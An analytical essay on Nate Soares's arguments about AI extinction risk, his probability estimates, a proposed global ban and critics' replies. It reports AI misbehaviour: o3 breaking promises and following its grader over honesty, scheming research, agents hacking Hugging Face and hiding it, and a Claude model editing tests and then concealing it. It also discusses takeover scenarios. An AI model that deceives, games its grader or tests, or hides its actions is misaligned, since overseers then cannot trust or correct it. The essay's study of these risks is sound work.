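One plan, which he discusses with an imaginary Ryan Greenblatt, is called eliciting latent knowledge. Developers would train a second system to report what the main AI knows, including whether it is thinking about deceiving them, and would then train the bad behaviour away. Soares expected this to fail. More training might not quickly correct an AI that had gained its new abilities outside training. The second system might also be unable to read the AI's new concepts, just as a tool for decoding what a mammal sees would be little use on a person thinking about abstract mathematics. A second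 system clever enough to read them would go through a turn of its own, and developers would have to keep it honest too.

He was friendlier to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and wanted more work on it. But he thought it would solve the central problem only if the tools still worked on the difficult concepts an AI would have after the turn, the AI's design happened to make it easy to direct, and researchers understood the AI deeply enough to direct it. He was sceptical of all three. The plan he praised most was John Wentworth's work on "natural abstractions", the idea that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so people could learn to recognise them even in an alien mind. Soares doubted this was true in the way the plan needed, but thought success would solve a big part of the problem.

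Soares's pessimism comes largely from his judgement about where researchers put their effort. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he called alignment a normal scientific problem, of a kind humanity has solved many times before, and said that the need to solve it before gaining much experience with AGI would not by itself destroy his hope. He lost hope because almost nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts. In the later essay he predicted "death by problem not assailed".

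He said he would start to think the odds might favour humanity if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred fairly independent plans of the kind he praised, even if he expected each plan to fail. In 2022 he saw only a handful of people doing such work. He guessed that the basic research on minds that MIRI supported would take a century, at the previous decade's pace, to produce enough knowledge to align one.

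This complaint depends on the argument for a sharp left turn, because Soares judged plans by whether they addressed it. Someone who thinks such a turn is unlikely will think many of the same researchers are working on the right problems. Soares considered that the central problem might not exist, but he thought this much less likely than one of a hundred serious attempts to solve it succeeding.

### Experiments on trained-in aims

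Experiments on current models can't show how a far more capable AI will behave, but they can test the argument's claim that a model may behave well for reasons its developers did not intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of its reinforcement learning. In this training, an automated grader scores the model's outputs, and the model becomes more likely to produce whatever scores well. The team wanted to know whether o3 was learning to do what its developers wanted or what it believed the grader would reward.

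While the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader behaves the same way as one that follows the developers. To make the model believe that the two disagreed, the researchers trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, saying that the grader preferred one style of code and OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If both copies wrote in the style they had been taught the grader preferred, the model was following the grader. The team did not just state the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want.

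They did this for four stages of training, with 36 altered copies of the model at each, and ran the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the model sided with the grader more as training went on. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but smaller and less certain on the other two. The model's preferences among users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed much less.

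In another test, of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows the share of trials in which the model broke its promise. In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

| Stage of o3's training | Model believes grader rewards finishing the task | Model believes grader rewards honesty | Difference |
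|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader wanted. The same pattern appeared in a second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports. Højmark and colleagues also checked their method on another model, gpt-oss-120b, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. In one comparison of coding styles, the original model shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points and the cheating one by 86, so the method detects the tendency it is meant to measure.

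These results support Soares's warning about tests. A developer who saw the late version break only 9% of its promises could easily conclude that it valued honesty, even though it would have broken 87% if it had believed something different about the grader. However, these versions of o3 had received no safety training, and the researchers confine their claims to the kinds of task they tested.

In the experiment, the tendency grew during ordinary training, without a sharp left turn, in a model far less capable than the AI Soares has in mind, and the researchers could measure it. This counts somewhat against his expectation that people would get little more warning than they already had in 2022. The results also suggest that the wrong goals may be fairly predictable. Højmark and colleagues describe seeking reward as a natural attractor, because it earns high scores under almost any grader.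 Soares had said only that nothing pulls an AI strongly towards its makers' goals, which is consistent with a strong pull towards the grader's approval. But developers who know which wrong goal to expect can look for it during training.

Safety training may not remove the tendency. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research on "scheming", in which an AI pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing something else. The two organisations found behaviour consistent with scheming in several leading models and developed an early training method to reduce it. According to Højmark and colleagues, the benefits of that training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. If models become more aware of their graders as they improve, this kind of training could become less reliable. That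 would be a gradual version of the failure Soares predicts, and developers would have more time to notice it.

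## The 2025 book, later estimates and their reception

In September 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. The title leaves out two conditions. In their central sentence, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, they write that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding of AI. The thesis is therefore a conditional estimate that doesn't cover whether or when anyone will build such a system.

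The thesis's condition "remotely like current techniques" is broader than it looks. In an October 2025 podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Soares said that Yudkowsky probably thought it more likely than he did that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could reach superintelligence. Soares leaned towards thinking that the field needed another insight. He therefore expects the dangerous system to come from a method nobody has yet invented, and the thesis covers that system only if the condition includes any method that produces an AI its makers don't understand. Soares calls such systems "grown rather than crafted".

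In the same interview he said that building superintelligence soon with such methods "would be a death sentence", but he was less sure how and when it would happen. He compared his position to that of a spectator at a chess game between a six-year-old and Magnus Carlsen, who can predict the winner but not the position just before the end. He could tell stories in which humanity had less than two years left and others in which it had twelve. He also described ways he could be wrong about the result, such as a secret "miracle team" that had worked out how intelligence works, though he thought this unlikely.

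The chess comparison explains how someone can be sure of an outcome without knowing the route, but it doesn't show that the outcome is certain in this case. Carlsen's record shows how well he plays, and he is playing to win. Most of what Soares has to prove is that a superintelligence would be humanity's opponent at all.

### The argument in "The Problem"

*The Problem* (Bensinger, Howe and colleagues, 2025), published a month before the book, set out MIRI's case in five steps. Bensinger wrote most of it and Soares reviewed it. It includes an estimate of "upward of 90%" for human extinction if governments don't respond aggressively and soon, but attributes this to MIRI's research leadership as a group, so it isn't Soares's personal figure.

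In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI won't stop at the human level, partly because transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. They expect a superintelligence to pursue goals persistently, since finishing a long and difficult project requires working around obstacles. They think its goals will be the wrong ones, because developers can train an AI's behaviour but can't reliably give it a chosen goal. They argue that such a superintelligence would be lethal, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and no rivals, and humans both use resources and could build a competing AI. They conclude that governments can still prevent this by halting development.

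To explain why humanity would lose a conflict with AI, Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to imagine a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people do. Each week would give the nation about 200 years of thought. They concede that experiments wouldn't speed up as much, just as a car that is 100 times faster doesn't make grocery shopping 100 times faster. But they expect the AI to work like space probe designers, who plan and simulate carefully so that they need few real tests.

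Yudkowsky and Soares would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be "moderately surprised" if it were still two decades away. This range is much narrower than the 5 to 80 years Soares gave in 2015.

### The figures of 2025 and 2026

In August 2025 Soares gave *The Times* of London his highest published estimate. PanARMENIAN's *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025) reports that he put the probability of extinction at "at least 95%" if current trends continue, and dev.ua's *Ex-Google engineer* reports the same number and condition. Both outlets were relaying the *Times* interview, but they also quote Soares stating the condition himself. He saw almost no chance of avoiding doom "if we don't veer off our current path".

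If the danger comes from superintelligence, this estimate is again the chance that the current path leads there multiplied by the chance of doom if it does. It can reach 95% only if both factors are at least 95%, and two factors of 97% would give only 94%. Soares must therefore be almost sure both that the current path eventually leads to superintelligence and that doom would follow. But the estimate assumes the current path, so it excludes the worlds in which governments stop the race. He told Clearer Thinking that most of his hope lies in those worlds, so his overall estimate, which includes them, should be lower.

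Soares (2026) used softer words a year later in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, writing that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, "the most likely outcome" is that everyone dies. That phrase is consistent with a probability of 60% or 99%. He also described the belief in at least a 10% chance of extinction as a "slightly weaker version" of his own view. The two forecasts are far apart, but Soares thinks either would justify stopping. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes the alarm that month when millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discussed odds of 10%, 20% or more.

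In October 2026, Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of *The Atlantic*, asked Soares on a podcast whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans would be gone in ten years. According to Gioino's *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026), Soares replied that it looked to him like "more than 50% that we don't have a decade". He added that he did not think the outcome was inevitable.

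| Date | Soares's estimate | Condition | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | At least 95% | Humanity stays on its current path | None |
| September 2025 | Everyone will die | Someone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods | None |
| September 2026 | Everyone dying is "the most likely outcome" | Much the same as in the book | None |
| October 2026 | More than 50% | None stated | Ten years |

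The last figure does not show a fall from 95%, because a ten-year estimate also depends on whether humanity stays on its current path and whether superintelligence arrives in that time. Suppose someone sees an 80% chance that humanity stays on its current path for the next decade, a 70% chance that superintelligence then arrives within that time, and a 95% chance of doom if it does. Their ten-year estimate is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 53%, but they could still put doom at 95% for a world that never changes course. Thompson's question also set the 50% threshold, so Soares's answer gives only a lower limit.

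Soares must now think superintelligence is more likely than not to arrive within ten years, because it can't kill everyone by 2036 unless somebody builds it by then. A year earlier he had declined to say whether it would take two years or twelve. His retirement savings are weaker evidence of when he expects it, because he stopped paying into the account about a decade ago, when his stated timelines were much vaguer.

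### From alignment research to a halt

In 2015 Soares thought building an aligned AI looked slightly more promising than global coordination, but he has since reversed that ranking. He told Kaste, in *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, that he had spent about ten years trying to work out how to make AI go well, and that it had been going poorly.

He explained the change in more detail to Clearer Thinking. The main reason was that AI had advanced much faster than alignment research, so he no longer expected the research to finish in time. MIRI had also held workshops to interest eminent mathematicians in the problem, but few took it up. He and his colleagues had looked for a simple mathematical model of an AI that would let people correct mistakes they had made in its goals, and they kept finding holes in the proposed solutions. Soares inferred that the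 real problem would be no easier. He doesn't claim that alignment is impossible, which a failed search wouldn't prove. He compares today's researchers to alchemists in 1100, who couldn't turn lead into gold, although modern physicists can.

Soares now wants a global ban on developing superintelligence, under which operators could keep running existing AI systems but not train new ones. He argues that governments could enforce the ban because only a few factories can make the specialised chips, and because the data centres that train leading models draw as much electricity as a small city. He expects enforcement to become harder as chips spread and training becomes more efficient. A human brain needs about as much power as a light bulb, so intelligence does not physically require a data centre the size of a town.

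The ban would have to cover everyone. Soares rejects a single joint project modelled on the Manhattan Project, because cooperation would not give anyone a second attempt after a fatal mistake. If a country defected, he would try diplomacy, then sabotage if that failed. According to Gioino, he told Thompson that he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres that had a real chance of producing a superintelligence. He doesn't think a ban can last forever, and would use the time to increase human intelligence, in the hope that smarter people could solve alignment.

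The halt Soares now proposes depends on governments, whose competence he has doubted for most of his life. His position is consistent if he thinks a halt is unlikely but every alternative is worse. A halt would also require less of governments than an alignment programme, since they can count chips even if they cannot judge a theory of minds.

### Warning shots

His strongest doubts about governments concerned whether an AI accident would prompt them to act. In 2021 he bet that the pandemic would not lead to a worldwide end to gain-of-function research. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, wrote that he had urged people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do good as efficiently as possible, to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. He judged that despite "valiant effort" they had achieved approximately nothing.

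He considered two reasons for hope. One was that AI might need only small or imprecise help from governments, a view he admitted he didn't really understand. The other was that sensible advisers might have been too junior, and would have more influence in another 20 years. He had some sympathy for this, but said its supporters needed to explain why those advisers would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

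Several readers thought he had drawn too much from one case. One listed strong government responses to other threats, including the Y2K computer bug, the September 11 attacks and the asteroids that governments now track. Another, in Britain, came away from the pandemic feeling that policy was easy to influence. A third pointed out that campaigners normally expect a significant reform to take six to ten years, and Soares was writing less than three years after the pandemic began. A defender answered that AI is much harder than any problem those governments had handled, so a normal performance would not be enough. That reply is fair if governments must solve alignment, but a ban on large training runs looks more like the controls governments already operate on nuclear material.

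In July 2026 about 700 AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and in many cases tried to hide what they had done. Gioino reports that Soares told Thompson the hack gave him hope because it had publicly demonstrated parts of his argument without any known lasting harm. Weeks later Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning that reached a very large audience. When Coxon contacted him a day or two before, Soares had suggested he consider organising his colleagues instead of quitting. "I'm super glad that he ignored my advice," Soares said.

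Soares did not retract the 2022 post, and the incident doesn't refute it. The post was about whether governments act, while in 2026 he welcomed public understanding. Still, he had told Carlsmith he expected few warning shots, and the incident was a visible and survivable one. His advice to Coxon also suggests he had underestimated how strongly people would respond to a warning.

### How sure should anyone be?

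Many of the book's admirers did not share its certainty. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, agreed with the thesis in *Book Review* except that he would add "probably" before "dies". Transformer's *Book Review* called the book a wake-up call but a chore to read. In *I enjoyed most of IABIED*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research called the first two parts the best available explanation of the risk for a general audience. He recommended skipping the last part and was not persuaded of the thesis. According to Clara Collier's critical review in the magazine *Asterisk*, *More Was Possible*, the blogger Scott Alexander also recommended the book but was much less certain of its main premise. Kraus (2025) wrote in Lawfare that the case for AI doom rests on three unsettled questions.

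A philosophy blogger gave the most explicit alternative estimate, a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone. The blogger listed five ways humanity might escape and gave each a probability, assuming the others had failed.

| Way out | Chance it works | Chance it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training produces a safe AI | 70% | 30% |
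| Better alignment methods succeed | 70% | 30% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 40% |
| The AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 80% |
| All five fail | | 2.6% |

Soares had said that this kind of calculation commits the multi-stage fallacy. The objection has some force here, because if ordinary training has failed, alignment is evidently hard, and a 70% chance that better methods will work looks generous. Cutting it to 30% raises the total to about 6%. But even if the last three ways out had no chance of working, the total would be 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%, which is still far below Soares's estimate. Most of the disagreement is about whether ordinary training will produce a safe AI. The blogger thinks this is likely because developers can reward friendly behaviour in many different settings and current models mostly behave well.

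Soares answered, and repeated to Clearer Thinking, that good behaviour in training is no evidence either way. He pointed instead to failures, describing a version of Anthropic's Claude that cheated on programming tasks by editing the tests, apologised when a user caught it, and then did it again but hid it better. As stated, his argument is too strong. Good behaviour across a wide range of unfamiliar situations is at least slight evidence that a model has good goals, unless a model with the wrong goals would be just as likely to behave that way.

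Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied to the blogger and called the review smart, substantive and written in good faith. He thought it got the most important part right.

The philosopher William MacAskill, who had found the book's arguments worse than he expected, put the risk of an AI takeover at roughly 1% to 40%, with his own estimate towards the low end. He gave these figures in the comments under Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He asked how anyone could be so confident that all current work will be insufficient, even if researchers gain extra time and the help of AI systems near human level. In a conversation with Shlegeris, Bensinger said that agreement on slowing down and monitoring AI matters far more to MIRI than whether the risk is 20–50% or higher. Shlegeris agreed that weaker claims matter most for decisions, but said that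 Soares and Yudkowsky had centred the book on a much stronger claim and failed to justify it. A 20% risk might well be enough to justify a halt, but that wouldn't be evidence that the risk is 95%.

### Whether gradual progress would help

Collier objected that the book depends on a fast takeoff and barely defends it. She argued that if AI improves gradually, researchers can learn from systems that resemble the dangerous ones, and humanity gets more than one attempt. Soares denies that the book depends on a fast takeoff. He told Clearer Thinking that an AI improving itself was "not central at all" to the thesis, although in 2015 he had "fairly strongly" expected a fast takeoff. Collier later conceded that she had used too extreme a version of the idea, but still thought the argument needed a sharp break between the first dangerous AI and everything before it.

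Harms answered Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. His central point, which Collier quotes in her response, is that a weak AI that tries to take over and fails may teach people something, but doesn't give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. Yudkowsky made the same argument in the comments under *The Problem*, using the analogy of a city raising a dragon that will one day be able to burn it down. Whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to mature, whatever the citizens learned from the baby has to hold for the adult the first time.

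A critic in that thread accepted that the two situations differ but asked why the lessons should probably fail to carry over, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Yudkowsky replied with an example in which two dozen things change once an AI can kill its observers. Researchers see early signs of twelve and imagine another six in advance, but miss the remaining six. The numbers are only illustrative, and the two sides dispute how many surprises there would be and how many would be fatal. Another commenter thought that three years with AI near the human level would make a takeover about three times less likely. That would reduce a 95% risk to about 32%, so Soares's confidence depends heavily on such a period being of little use.

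Collier also doubted that intelligence alone would be enough for a takeover. The book's fictional AI, Sable, eventually releases a virus, and biologists she had consulted were extremely sceptical that anyone could engineer one without many slow experiments. She expected a wide range of AI systems to outperform human experts and still be unable to defeat humanity, in which case much would depend on how people respond. MIRI's comparison with space probes is a partial reply, because careful planning reduces the number of tests needed but can't supply data that nobody has collected.

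### Objections to the ban

MacAskill also disagreed about what to do. In his review, which Bensinger quotes, he called a ban extremely unlikely and warned that a poor one could do harm, for instance by stopping the leading companies while their rivals caught up. He preferred many technical and political measures that would each help a little. He also recalled trying to interest a potential donor who could have doubled charitable funding for AI safety. The attempt failed because the donor equated AI safety with stopping AI and thought that was a dumb idea.

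Bensinger had taken the review as a call for governments to sit back. MacAskill denied this, saying that he supported government monitoring of computing power and wanted society to have more options. This brings him fairly close to one of the book's main proposals, international monitoring that begins at around eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. Bensinger argued that even people who doubt the need for a halt should want such monitoring now, because without it nobody will be able to stop later if the evidence gets worse. Another commenter asked MacAskill how his smaller measures were supposed to add up to a delay of several decades, or to an AI that doesn't kill everyone.
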